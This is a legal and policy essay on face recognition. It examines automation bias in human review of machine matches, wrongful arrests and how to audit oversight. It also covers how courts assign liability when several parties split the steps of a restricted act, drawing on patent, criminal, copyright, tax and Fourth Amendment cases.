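In those tests, people had to find a match among several candidates. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, examined what happens when the machine has already given an answer. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of photos were to show the same person. Some volunteers saw a label giving an earlier decision, "same" or "different", which they believed a computer or another person had made. Others saw no label. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the scale, whether volunteers thought the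 decision came from a computer or a person, even though they trusted people less than computers.

The experimenters also found that the volunteers were no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, so they were still looking carefully. But they had changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to help much. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has written down her own is more promising.

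In a newer set of experiments, *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) gave volunteers the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The volunteers did better with its help than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and left many of its mistakes in place. This happened even when the mistakes were on pairs of faces that people usually find easy.

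Most of these volunteers were not professionals, and their mistakes could not send anyone to prison. An examiner with hours to spend on one comparison should do better, as the trained group in the passport study did. But a company can't support a claim of human oversight just by showing that somebody looked at the photographs.

The niece who names her aunt in a photo app is in a much better position. People are very good at recognising faces they know well, even in bad pictures, but often poor at matching strangers' faces. The niece can also use other clues, such as what her aunt was wearing at Christmas. So when a system relies on a person to confirm a face, it matters a great deal whether that person has met the individual in the picture.

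### Wrongful arrests

Police departments usually describe a face match as a lead that an officer must check. In several American cases, people checked the match and police still arrested the wrong person.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an old driving-licence photo of him to a poor still from the shop's security video. Detectives put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had seen the theft only on video, as the ACLU explained when it sued on his behalf. In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face match and a photo line-up.

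Both cases nominally had two human checks after the software, an investigator and a witness, but the witness was not independent of the software. A face search finds people who look like the person in the video. If police put the best lookalike in a line-up with five people chosen in some other way, a witness who picks the lookalike mostly confirms that the software found a resemblance. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that officers would not make arrests on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. That rule is better than requiring another human check, because it makes officers look for evidence that the face search didn't produce.

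In Jason Killinger's case, a business and the police each did part of the work. In 2023 the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched him to a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. Killinger says that he had shown the officer identification in his own name, and that fingerprints later proved he was not the banned man. His lawsuit was ongoing in September 2026, when the Innocence Project and the ACLU began supporting him, as Burt reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match* (2026).

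If Killinger's account is right, the officer had the information to reach a different conclusion and the authority to act on it, but he believed a computer's match over a driving licence. The human step failed even though nobody had designed it to fail. The split also let the casino point out that it had not arrested anyone, and let the police point out that they had not run the search.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Elish named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism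 fell on the operators and pilots.

The Detroit cases fit her description in part. After Woodruff's arrest became public, the police chief, James White, blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. That explanation suited a department that wanted to keep using face recognition, but it was also largely true. Nothing in the software stopped the detectives from looking for other evidence, so they weren't clicker agents. Elish's idea applies best to someone who could not have done otherwise, such as a reviewer with a few seconds for each match. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because punishment may make a careless detective investigate better next time but won't change a clicker's next decision.

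### Signs of a real human step

A human step is real if the person could reach a different result from the machine's and sometimes would. An auditor can look for signs of this without knowing what the person was thinking.

One test is whether the reviewer had **information** that the machine did not. Uber's team could have heard from the drivers, and the Reno officer had a driving licence to look at. A reviewer who sees only the machine's score and the photograph it chose can do little except agree or guess. The auditor should ask to see the reviewer's screen, because a policy document may list material that nobody opens.

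**Time** per case is easy to calculate. A reviewer who clears 600 matches in an eight-hour shift has an average of 48 seconds for each, without subtracting breaks. That may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but not to phone anyone. Log files usually show how long each case stayed open, and many four-second approvals in a row are strong evidence that the human step isn't real.

The test of **authority** is what happens when the reviewer says no. LiveVox's clickers could not skip a number without logging out. In other workplaces, a reviewer may need a manager's signature to use the "reject" button, or may miss a daily target by stopping to investigate. A reviewer has less authority than the job description suggests if they can agree with one click but must write a page of explanation to disagree.

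The last sign is a **recorded rate of disagreement** between reviewers and the machine's answers. Uber gave the Amsterdam appeal court no such figures. A company that has never counted these disagreements will struggle to show that its reviewers make any difference. But the rate is easy to misread, especially when it is low.

Reviewers who never disagree with the software may be rubber-stamping its results, or the software may be right. If it makes one mistake in every thousand matches, even a perfect reviewer has about a 61% chance of finding nothing to correct in 500 matches. Zero disagreements in 500 matches is therefore very weak evidence of rubber-stamping, but zero in 50,000 would be very strong evidence, since the reviewer should have seen about fifty mistakes.

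A higher rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that she wrongly rejects. Then:

disagreement rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The company can usually report only the total, and very different reviewers can produce the same total. Suppose two people each check 10,000 matches, 200 of which are wrong.

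| | Careful reviewer | Poor reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches caught, out of 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Correct matches rejected, out of 9,800 | 100 | 260 |
| Total disagreements | 280 | 280 |
| Disagreement rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The careful reviewer lets through 20 wrong matches and the poor one lets through 180, yet both disagree with the software at the same rate. If the company sets a target for that rate, the poor reviewer can meet it by rejecting matches at random.

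To tell them apart, the auditor needs cases with known answers. Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of ordinary luggage. A company can similarly insert face matches it knows to be wrong and count how many its reviewers catch. The planted pairs should be close lookalikes, since those are the errors that good software makes. They should also be rare, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A test in which every third match is wrong would make the reviewers look better than they are in their normal work.

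## Holding one party responsible for steps taken by several

An auditor can find out whether a reviewer really decides by planting wrong matches. But if the reviewer works for a shop and the software belongs to a vendor, the auditor still won't know who should answer for the result, because the shop and the vendor can each say they did only part of what the rule forbids.

American patent law has the most developed test for when one party is responsible for steps taken by several. A method patent protects a way of doing something, described as a list of steps. A company infringes the patent only if it performs every step, or performs some and a court attributes the rest to it. Patent law does not bind courts interpreting privacy statutes, but it is relevant because patent judges spent years considering the argument that dividing the steps among several parties avoids liability, and they changed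 their minds about it.

### How companies divided patented methods

BMC Resources had patented a way of paying bills by telephone with a debit card and no PIN. The method needed a payment processor, a debit network and the customer's bank, and no single company performed every step. BMC sued Paymentech, one of the processors. In *BMC Resources, Inc. v. Paymentech, L.P.* (2007), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled for Paymentech because it had not performed all the steps and did not control those who performed the others, according to Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit clarifies standard for proving joint infringement* (2007).

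According to the patent blog The Formicary (2007), the court said a company can't avoid infringement by getting somebody else to carry out a step on its behalf, because that would let the "mastermind" go free. But the judges conceded that independent companies might avoid infringement by dealing with each other at arm's length.

The court had a decent reason to accept that companies could sometimes avoid liability by dividing the steps of a patented method among themselves. A company can directly infringe a patent without knowing it exists, so if courts added up the acts of unconnected companies, a bank could be liable for processing an ordinary payment because of what strangers did before and after it. The court also thought that patent owners could usually prevent the problem by describing the method so that one party performs all of it, according to Mondaq's *The Federal Circuit Rejects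 Joint Infringement of a Patent*.

The next year's case was more like a photo app. Muniauction had a patent on running bond auctions online and had won $77 million from Thomson, a competitor. The bidder performed some of the steps, and the auctioneer's computer system performed most (Noonan, 2008). The Federal Circuit threw out the award. It required one party to control or direct the whole process, and "arms-length cooperation" was not enough, according to The Formicary (2008). Thomson controlled access to its system and told bidders how to use it, but that didn't make Thomson responsible for their steps.

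Muniauction might have won if its patent had used a different verb. Nutter's *Method Claim Drafting Strategies in Light of Federal Circuit Opinions* suggests that the patent should have mentioned *receiving* bid data instead of *inputting* it. A bidder inputs a bid, but the auctioneer's computer receives it. In the same way, when a user types her aunt's name into a photo app, the software receives the name and stores it with the aunt's pictures. A rule against "entering" names would apply to the user, while a rule against "recording" them might apply to the software company.

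The dispute that finally changed the law was between Akamai and Limelight, two companies that deliver other companies' web content from their own servers, where they store copies of files so that pages load quickly. Akamai sued in 2006 over a patent owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Limelight performed every step of one version of the patented method except "tagging", in which customers marked the files they wanted its network to deliver. A jury found that Limelight infringed. The trial judge first let the verdict stand, then overturned it because of *Muniauction*.

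In 2012 the Federal Circuit tried a different doctrine, deciding that Limelight could be liable for *inducing* infringement, meaning encouraging it, even if no single party had infringed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Technologies, Inc* (2014), holding that a company can't induce an infringement that nobody commits. The justices acknowledged that a would-be infringer could escape liability by dividing the steps with somebody whose conduct the law doesn't attribute to it, but they did not think this justified changing the rules on inducement, according to Justia's *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Techs., Inc* (2014). The Federal Circuit was still free to reconsider its own rule on direct infringement, according to JD Supra's *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Technologies, Inc*.

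The Supreme Court's reasoning causes problems well outside patent law. A law against helping someone break a rule does not apply when the helper and the person helped each do half of what the rule forbids, because neither has broken the rule.

### The 2015 test

In *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc.* (2015), ten Federal Circuit judges unanimously agreed to hold one party responsible for another's steps in two situations, when it directs or controls the other's performance and when the two form a joint enterprise.

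A company already directed or controlled a step if it acted through an agent or made a contract for somebody else to perform the step. The 2015 decision added that a company also does so if it:

- makes taking part in an activity, or receiving a benefit, conditional on performing one or more steps of the method, *and*
- establishes the manner or timing of that performance.

A joint enterprise requires all four of these elements:

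1. an agreement among the members, which can be express or implied
2. a common purpose for the group to carry out
3. a "community of pecuniary interest" in that purpose, which roughly means a shared financial stake
4. an equal right to a voice in directing the enterprise, and so an equal right of control.

Each member of a joint enterprise is responsible for the others' steps as if it had performed them all. Whether either situation exists is a question of fact, which the jury decides in a jury trial. The judges also accepted that other facts might justify attributing one party's steps to another in future cases.

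The court then reinstated the verdict against Limelight. Limelight's standard contract made customers responsible for identifying their content through its current process. If a customer's server was down, Limelight did not have to deliver anything. A customer who wanted the service therefore had to perform the steps Limelight did not perform itself, which met the first condition.

As for manner and timing, Limelight sent each new customer a welcome letter naming a technical account manager who would lead the set-up. The letter also assigned the customer a web address to build into its pages, a process that included the tagging. Limelight gave step-by-step instructions, and customers who didn't follow them couldn't use the service. Its engineers helped with installation, tested the result and stayed on call. The court concluded that customers did not "merely take Limelight's guidance and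 act independently".

Limelight's customers were not its employees, they chose which of their own files to tag, and they had done nothing wrong. The judges explained in a footnote that "vicarious liability" is a slightly misleading name for the doctrine, because the term normally means responsibility for somebody else's wrong. The ruling is relevant to split systems because it held Limelight responsible for steps that were harmless until someone combined them with Limelight's own.

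However, the appeal court found only that the jury had heard enough evidence to reach its verdict, so another jury could perhaps have found Limelight not liable under a similar contract.

The condition doesn't have to be in a contract or in software. In *Eli Lilly v. Teva* (2017), doctors told cancer patients to take folic acid before receiving a drug and could withhold the drug from patients who hadn't. The Federal Circuit attributed the patients' step to the doctors. It also said guidance or instruction alone isn't enough, which matters to a vendor whose manual merely recommends that customers add names.

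### A vendor that needs its customers to supply names

Suppose a rule forbids companies to identify people by matching their faces and attaching names, and a court borrows the 2015 test to apply the rule. One vendor sells shops a system that alerts staff when someone on a list walks in. The shop has to upload each person's photograph and name in the vendor's format before the cameras will work. Another company makes a photo app in which naming is optional.

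| | Limelight | Shop alert system | Photo app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left to the customer | Tagging files | Uploading names and photographs | Typing a name |
| What the customer loses by not doing it | The whole service | Every alert | Search by name, though grouping still works |
| Who sets the manner or timing | Limelight, through its instructions and assigned address | The vendor, through its format and set-up process | Mostly the user, who can type anything at any time |
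| Is the step attributable to the company? | Yes, the jury found | Probably | Doubtful |

The photo app is the hardest to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the benefit. The better test seems to be whether the customer would still have a useful product without the step. The niece would, since she'd still have two hundred pictures of the same woman in one place. A plaintiff could say that the benefit is being able to search for the aunt by name, which the niece can't do until she types the name. But almost any feature depends on somebody using it, and by that reasoning the maker of a word processor makes printing a libel conditional on typing it.

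The shop system also resembles *Muniauction*, where bidders had to enter their bids through the auctioneer's system to take part. In 2008 that was not enough to hold the auctioneer responsible for the bidders' steps, but it probably would be now. The 2015 judges overruled their earlier decisions to the extent that those had supported a narrower test.

A shop that hires the vendor to match faces could also be responsible for the matching, because contracting for someone else to perform steps is one of the older forms of direction or control. The vendor could be responsible for the naming at the same time, so neither avoids responsibility just because the other did part of the work.

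Joint enterprise is less likely to apply to a vendor and its customers, who rarely have an equal say in running the product. It also doesn't fit Project NOLA and the New Orleans police very well. They shared the aim of finding wanted people, but Project NOLA is a non-profit that runs its own network, so a shared financial stake and equal control would be hard to show. Joint enterprise would better fit two companies that combine one's collection of faces with the other's list of names, divide the revenue and run the service through a joint committee.

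A court might still decline to borrow the patent test. A method patent lists every step, so judges know exactly which acts they must attribute to one party. But under *G.T. v. Samsung*, BIPA's main duties depend on who controls the data, not on who performed which step. The patent test is more useful for rules that prohibit an act, such as identifying someone, when several parties contribute to it.

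### Acting through an innocent person

Criminal law deals with acts divided among several people partly through the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who uses someone unwitting to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. The U.S. federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they or another person performed it directly.

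In *United States v. Giles* (1937), decided before Congress enacted that provision, a bank teller hid a shortage by holding back customers' deposit slips. The bank's bookkeeper, who knew nothing about it, then recorded false balances. The teller had never touched the ledger, but the Supreme Court held that he had made the false entries.

The teller was guilty even though the bookkeeper took the step that completed the offence, and the bookkeeper did not have to be guilty of anything. Innocent agency therefore avoids the difficulty in *Limelight*, where nobody could be liable for inducing infringement because nobody had infringed.

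Suppose it were a federal crime to identify jurors from courtroom photographs. A firm that wanted their names might pay online workers to compare pairs of faces without telling them why. If the firm knew it was identifying jurors, it could hardly defend itself by pointing out that a worker had made the match.

But the prosecutor must show that the firm *wilfully* caused the act and had any other knowledge or intent the crime requires. A software company that merely foresees that some customer may misuse its product doesn't meet that standard. The provision covers only federal crimes, so it doesn't apply to violations of BIPA.

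### Helping someone else break a rule

If a customer breaks a rule, the vendor may be liable for aiding and abetting. Justice Kagan set out the federal requirements in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The helper must take an affirmative step to further the offence and intend to facilitate it. An ordinary merchant isn't liable just for knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

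A 1943 case shows what a merchant has to do to become liable. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor named John Tate. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. Direct Sales gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, and it kept doing so after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

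By contrast, the Court dismissed the claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Victims of an ISIS attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter and other social media companies. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms promoted its material. The Court found that the companies had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users and had at most "stood back and watched". The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the victims had to show that the companies helped with the attack itself, not just that they helped ISIS in general.

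Mexico's case against seven American gun manufacturers failed for similar reasons. Mexico said the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The justices had little doubt that illegal sales occurred and that the manufacturers knew about them. But Mexico had not named the dealers or identified particular illegal sales. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico itself said the manufacturers treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. The suit also had to overcome a statute that protects gun companies, but the Court based its account of aiding and abetting on general principles.

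These decisions strongly protect a company that sells face recognition software to police departments generally, even if it knows that a few of them are probably ignoring a local ban. Selling through resellers would make its intent even harder to prove. The company would have less protection if it offered a special price to a department it knew was under a ban and sent staff to help run the forbidden searches.

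A company that runs the searches on its own servers has a weaker argument that it was passive, because it does something for each customer each time, unlike the gun manufacturers. The plaintiff still has to prove that the company intended to help with a violation, but there is at least a record of what the company did and for whom.

The Supreme Court also said that failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the helper had a separate duty to act. A vendor that could easily have blocked forbidden searches but didn't may therefore avoid liability. Legislators who want vendors to check what customers are doing will generally need to require it explicitly.

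### Serving customers who are known to infringe

The record companies that sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had better evidence that the defendant knew what its users were doing. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and said that this had ended 98% of the infringement identified. But in that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

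All nine justices agreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider must *intend* people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement. The Court's example was the software companies in *Grokster* (2005), which promoted their file-sharing programs as tools for infringing copyright.
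- **A service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

Cox had done neither. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) says the ruling continues the Court's practice of treating contributory liability in copyright and patent law in parallel. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority also seems to have rejected an older test, under which a company could be liable for knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it.

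Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. She would have let courts apply the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, and infer intent when a supplier knows that a wrong is substantially certain to follow. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person can be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot.

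Cox still won on her approach because it knew which connection someone had used but not who had used it. That person could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A face search company that requires each customer to log in might know much more, since it could connect a complaint about a search to the account that ran it. On the majority's approach, that knowledge would not make the company liable unless it also encouraged the misuse or sold a service that had few other uses.

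Copyright law can also hold a company *vicariously* liable, whatever its intent, if it has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The jury found Cox liable on this ground too, but an appeals court disagreed because Cox had not profited directly. If a court applied similar reasoning to a ban on naming strangers, a vendor that charged for every name would be more likely to be held liable than one that charged a flat monthly fee.

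Like the patent cases, *Cox* doesn't bind a court reading a privacy statute. But Justice Thomas also relied on a broader principle, that when Congress wants to make people liable for others' wrongs, it ordinarily says so. A company could cite that principle in a case under any federal law that doesn't mention helpers.

The table applies three of these tests by analogy to a company that sells face-matching software. The last two columns assume that a customer has used the software to break a rule.

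| What the company does | Are the customer's steps attributable to it? | Aiding and abetting | Contributory liability under *Cox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells software with many lawful uses, knowing that some customers will break the rule | No | No | No |
| Keeps serving a known rule-breaker on its usual terms | No | Doubtful | No |
| Advertises the software as a way to name strangers illegally | Not for that reason alone | Likely, if it helped with a particular violation | Yes |
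| Sells software with no significant lawful use | Not for that reason alone | Depends on its intent | Yes |
| Requires customers to supply names in a set way before the software works | Probably | Only if it intends to help break the rule | Only if it also encourages violations or has tailored the software to them |

Contracts, set-up guides and a test of what happens when the customer leaves the name blank could be enough to show attribution. For the other two columns, an investigator will usually need advertisements, sales emails or records of special treatment, because a company that sold everyone the same useful product on the same terms will probably not be held responsible under them, even if it knew what some buyers were doing with it.

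## Treating a series of lawful steps as one unlawful act

Holding one company responsible for every step does not help a regulator if each step is lawful. For example, if a rule allows both matching faces and typing names, a vendor responsible for both has not broken the rule unless a court can judge the two acts together. Courts do combine acts this way in several areas of law, but there is always some limit on which acts they may combine.

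### Three deposits of $9,000

An American bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Suppose a customer deposits $27,000 in cash as three deposits of $9,000. If she makes them all on one day and the bank knows they are hers, Treasury rules require it to add them together and report the total. If she makes one deposit a day for three days, no day's total exceeds $10,000 and the bank doesn't have to file this report.

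She may still have committed a crime. Since 1986 a federal statute, 31 U.S.C. § 5324, has banned "structuring", which means splitting a transaction to keep the bank from having to report it. The offense depends on her purpose, so a café owner who deposits $9,000 of takings on each of the same three days has done nothing wrong, even though the two bank statements look identical.

The daily total is easy to calculate, but a customer who knows about it can easily avoid it by returning the next day. The structuring ban also covers money split across days, though a prosecutor has to prove why the customer split it.

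In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered how much the prosecutor must prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it must report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went round the local banks buying cheques for $9,500 each. He paid off $76,000 this way, which works out at eight cheques.

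Ratzlaf admitted that he had been avoiding the reports, but five justices reversed his conviction because the law then punished only people who broke it "willfully". They read this as requiring proof that he knew splitting the money was illegal, and the trial judge had told the jury that the government didn't need to prove that.

Justice Ginsburg argued that people split transactions for many reasons. Some fear a report will attract burglars, and others want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. In 1873 the Court had said that a man who owed $20 could lawfully pay with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more. Many Americans made a $10,000 gift on December 31 and another the next day because the tax exemption applied to each calendar year.

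The four dissenters replied that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so can hardly claim to be surprised. This is a good answer to Ratzlaf, because casino staff had told him that such transactions had to be reported. It is a weaker answer to a shopkeeper who has heard that deposits over $10,000 require paperwork and splits hers because she thinks it saves everyone trouble.

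Later in 1994, Congress sided with the dissenters by giving structuring its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". The current text, in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, allows up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years if the offender was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors must still prove that the customer meant to avoid the report, but not that she knew this was a crime.

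The worry about the shopkeeper proved realistic. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over suspected structuring. The money was legal in about nine out of ten cases where its source was clear. Two years later Congress left the ban on structuring unchanged but barred the agency from seizing money for it unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner had split it to hide some other crime.

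### The step transaction doctrine

Tax courts combine steps more freely. How much tax someone owes often depends on the form of a deal, so people insert extra steps to change the form. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can ignore the steps in between and tax the overall result. Courts use three tests and have never settled on one:

- **Binding commitment:** when the first step took place, was anyone legally bound to take the later ones?
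- **End result:** did the parties intend from the outset to reach the final result, with each step as a part of the plan?
- **Mutual interdependence:** would the early steps have been pointless without the later ones?

*Heyen v. United States*, a 1991 appeal, shows how the tests can give different results when the intermediate steps belong to other people. An elderly woman gave shares to 29 people in amounts small enough to escape gift tax. Nearly all of them promptly signed the shares over, and the shares went to her family. The court treated the transfers as gifts from her to her family, which were too large to escape the tax. She might have avoided the tax under the binding commitment test, since a recipient who kept the shares would probably have broken no contract. She would still have owed it under the end result test, because she had wanted her family to have the shares all along.

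The doctrine doesn't combine every series of steps. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), a family exchanged its McDonald's restaurants for shares in the company and sold almost all the shares within a year. The tax authorities argued that this amounted to selling the restaurants for cash. The Tax Court disagreed because it found that the family had intended to keep the shares when it made the exchange and changed its mind later. Courts may also ignore an unnecessary step that a taxpayer took, but they generally won't invent one, such as a sale that never happened, and tax her on it.

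The interdependence test would distinguish the photo app from the shop alert system, much as the patent test did, because only the alerts are useless without the customer's names. The end result test requires evidence of a plan, such as a design document or a contract between the firm that groups the faces and the firm that holds the names.

Applying these tests to a criminal statute would be riskier, because a judge's choice between the end result test and the binding commitment test could then decide whether someone goes to prison. A taxpayer who loses under the step transaction doctrine usually just has to pay the tax she would have owed anyway, with interest and perhaps a penalty.

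### Products that the buyer finishes

A company can also leave the last step of making the restricted thing to its customer. In *Deepsouth Packing v. Laitram* (1972), the restricted thing was a patented machine for removing the veins from shrimp. Laitram held the American patents, which did not apply abroad. Deepsouth made all the parts in the United States and shipped them in three boxes to foreign customers, who could put the machine together in less than an hour.

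Deepsouth openly told a Brazilian customer that it could make the whole machine in the United States as long as two of the parts stayed unassembled until they reached Brazil. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Deepsouth. In the majority's view, a patent on a combination of parts covers only the assembled combination, so nobody had "made" the invention in the United States. The company's intentions were irrelevant because the statute did not refer to them.

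Congress responded twelve years later, in 1984, by adding Section 271(f) to the Patent Act. It makes a company liable if it supplies from the United States "all or a substantial portion" of an invention's components and actively induces someone to combine them abroad. A company can also be liable for supplying a single component that is specially made for the invention and has no other substantial use, if it knows this and intends the component to be combined with the others abroad.

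Section 271(f) stops a company from repeating what Deepsouth did, but it doesn't cover every other way of dividing production. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), Microsoft sent master copies of Windows to foreign manufacturers, who copied them and installed the copies on computers. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied the installed copies from the United States. In *Life Technologies v. Promega* (2017), a company shipped one of the five components of a genetic testing kit to Britain. The Court held that a single component can't be a "substantial portion", however important it is, but it did not rule on specially made components.

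The Court took a broader view of unfinished products in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires commercial gun sellers to have licences, mark their guns with serial numbers and run background checks. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule applying those duties to some kits that buyers turn into working guns. Makers and buyers of the kits argued that a kit is not yet a weapon.

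The Court upheld the rule against that challenge by 7 votes to 2. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one. Someone may say he has bought a table from IKEA when it is still in the box, and a writer may ask a friend to read her novel before it is complete. The Act's wording also supported the rule, because it covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, so Congress had plainly thought about things that don't fire yet.

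The ruling is narrower than its result suggests. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the government could win by showing that it was valid for some kits. The Court accepted that other kits might need so much work that nobody would call them weapons. It didn't say where the line falls, so sellers of kits near it won't know whether the rule covers them until a court decides another case.

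*Deepsouth* and *VanDerStok* had different outcomes mainly because Congress had worded the statutes differently. Under a rule against "making" a face recognition system, a vendor that ships the software without names could raise Deepsouth's defence. Wording the rule to cover software that customers can readily use to name strangers would avoid this.

Even then, how long the last step takes can be misleading. Typing the aunt's name takes two seconds, but only someone who already knows her can do it, whereas almost any buyer can finish the simplest kits. Software that works with any list of names and photographs is more like those kits.

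### Baltimore's aerial photographs

The closest match to a split system is a programme in which cameras recorded anonymous dots and people worked out who the dots were. The Baltimore police ran it for six months in 2020 with a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems. Community activists sued, and the case reached all fifteen judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes the system in detail.

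Several planes circled Baltimore and took pictures every second, with each picture covering about 32 square miles. Weather permitting, they photographed around 90% of the city for about twelve hours a day. The contract set two limits that the technology did not require. It restricted the resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, so no face, clothing or number plate was visible, and it restricted flights to daylight.

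The planes identified nobody. After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the police could ask for a report, and the contractor's 15 to 25 analysts would follow the dots forwards and backwards in time from the scene. They aimed to deliver a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller one within 72. The report could show where each person had come from and gone, whom they had met, and where those people had been. The contract also allowed the company to link its software to the city's street cameras, number-plate readers and gunshot detectors, so a street camera might show the face of someone the planes had recorded only as a dot.

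The contractor was supposed to keep the pictures for 45 days. Auditors from New York University's Policing Project found that it kept everything for the first three months, partly because of technical problems. After that, it kept a whole day's pictures if any of them was relevant to a police request, and there were enough requests that it kept most days. By the end of the programme it had almost 6.7 million images. In early 2021, the police and the contractor deleted all but 14.2% of the imagery.

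The trial judge had refused to halt the programme. He thought that "anonymous dots" revealed little, that nightfall would interrupt every track, and that the activists were unfairly combining separate police methods. He reasoned that using one more investigative tool didn't turn a whole investigation into a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant.

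The Fourth Circuit reversed him by 8 votes to 7. Chief Judge Gregory relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had used. The Supreme Court said that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, even though anyone might have seen them at any one moment.

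Gregory thought identities were easy to deduce. Most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst who followed a dot to a house could pick up a dot leaving the same house the next morning. Police could then check the address against their own records. He also cited a study of 1.5 million phone users, which found that four random points were enough to single out 95% of them. That evidence is a little weaker than he suggested, because the researchers showed only that four points usually match one person's trail in the data. Attaching a name to the trail takes another source, though the Baltimore police had plenty of those.

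Gregory's answer to the trial judge is the most useful part of the opinion for judging a split system. He held that looking at the aerial data was itself the search, because of what people could deduce from it with the help of other records. He did not reach that result by adding up the photographs, the street cameras and the analysts' reasoning. The police in *Carpenter* had also needed other information to reconstruct the suspect's movements. Treating the human deduction as a separate and innocent step would, in his words, allow "inference to insulate a search".

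On this reasoning, a court judges the software's output by what users can readily do with it, so it doesn't matter that people did the identifying or that it took them hours. Some judges interpreting Illinois's biometric privacy act have similarly asked whether a company *could* identify someone from a face template.

Judge Wilkinson's dissent first objected on procedural grounds. He thought there was nothing left to halt because the programme had ended, and the judges were relying on a record of fewer than a hundred pages that the parties had put together in a few weeks. On the merits, he argued that the planes could follow people only outdoors and for twelve hours at most, and that an analyst couldn't tell whether the person leaving a building was the one who had gone in. The Supreme Court had allowed police to photograph a back garden from a thousand feet without a warrant, so he could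 not see why showing people as dots on a public street was worse.

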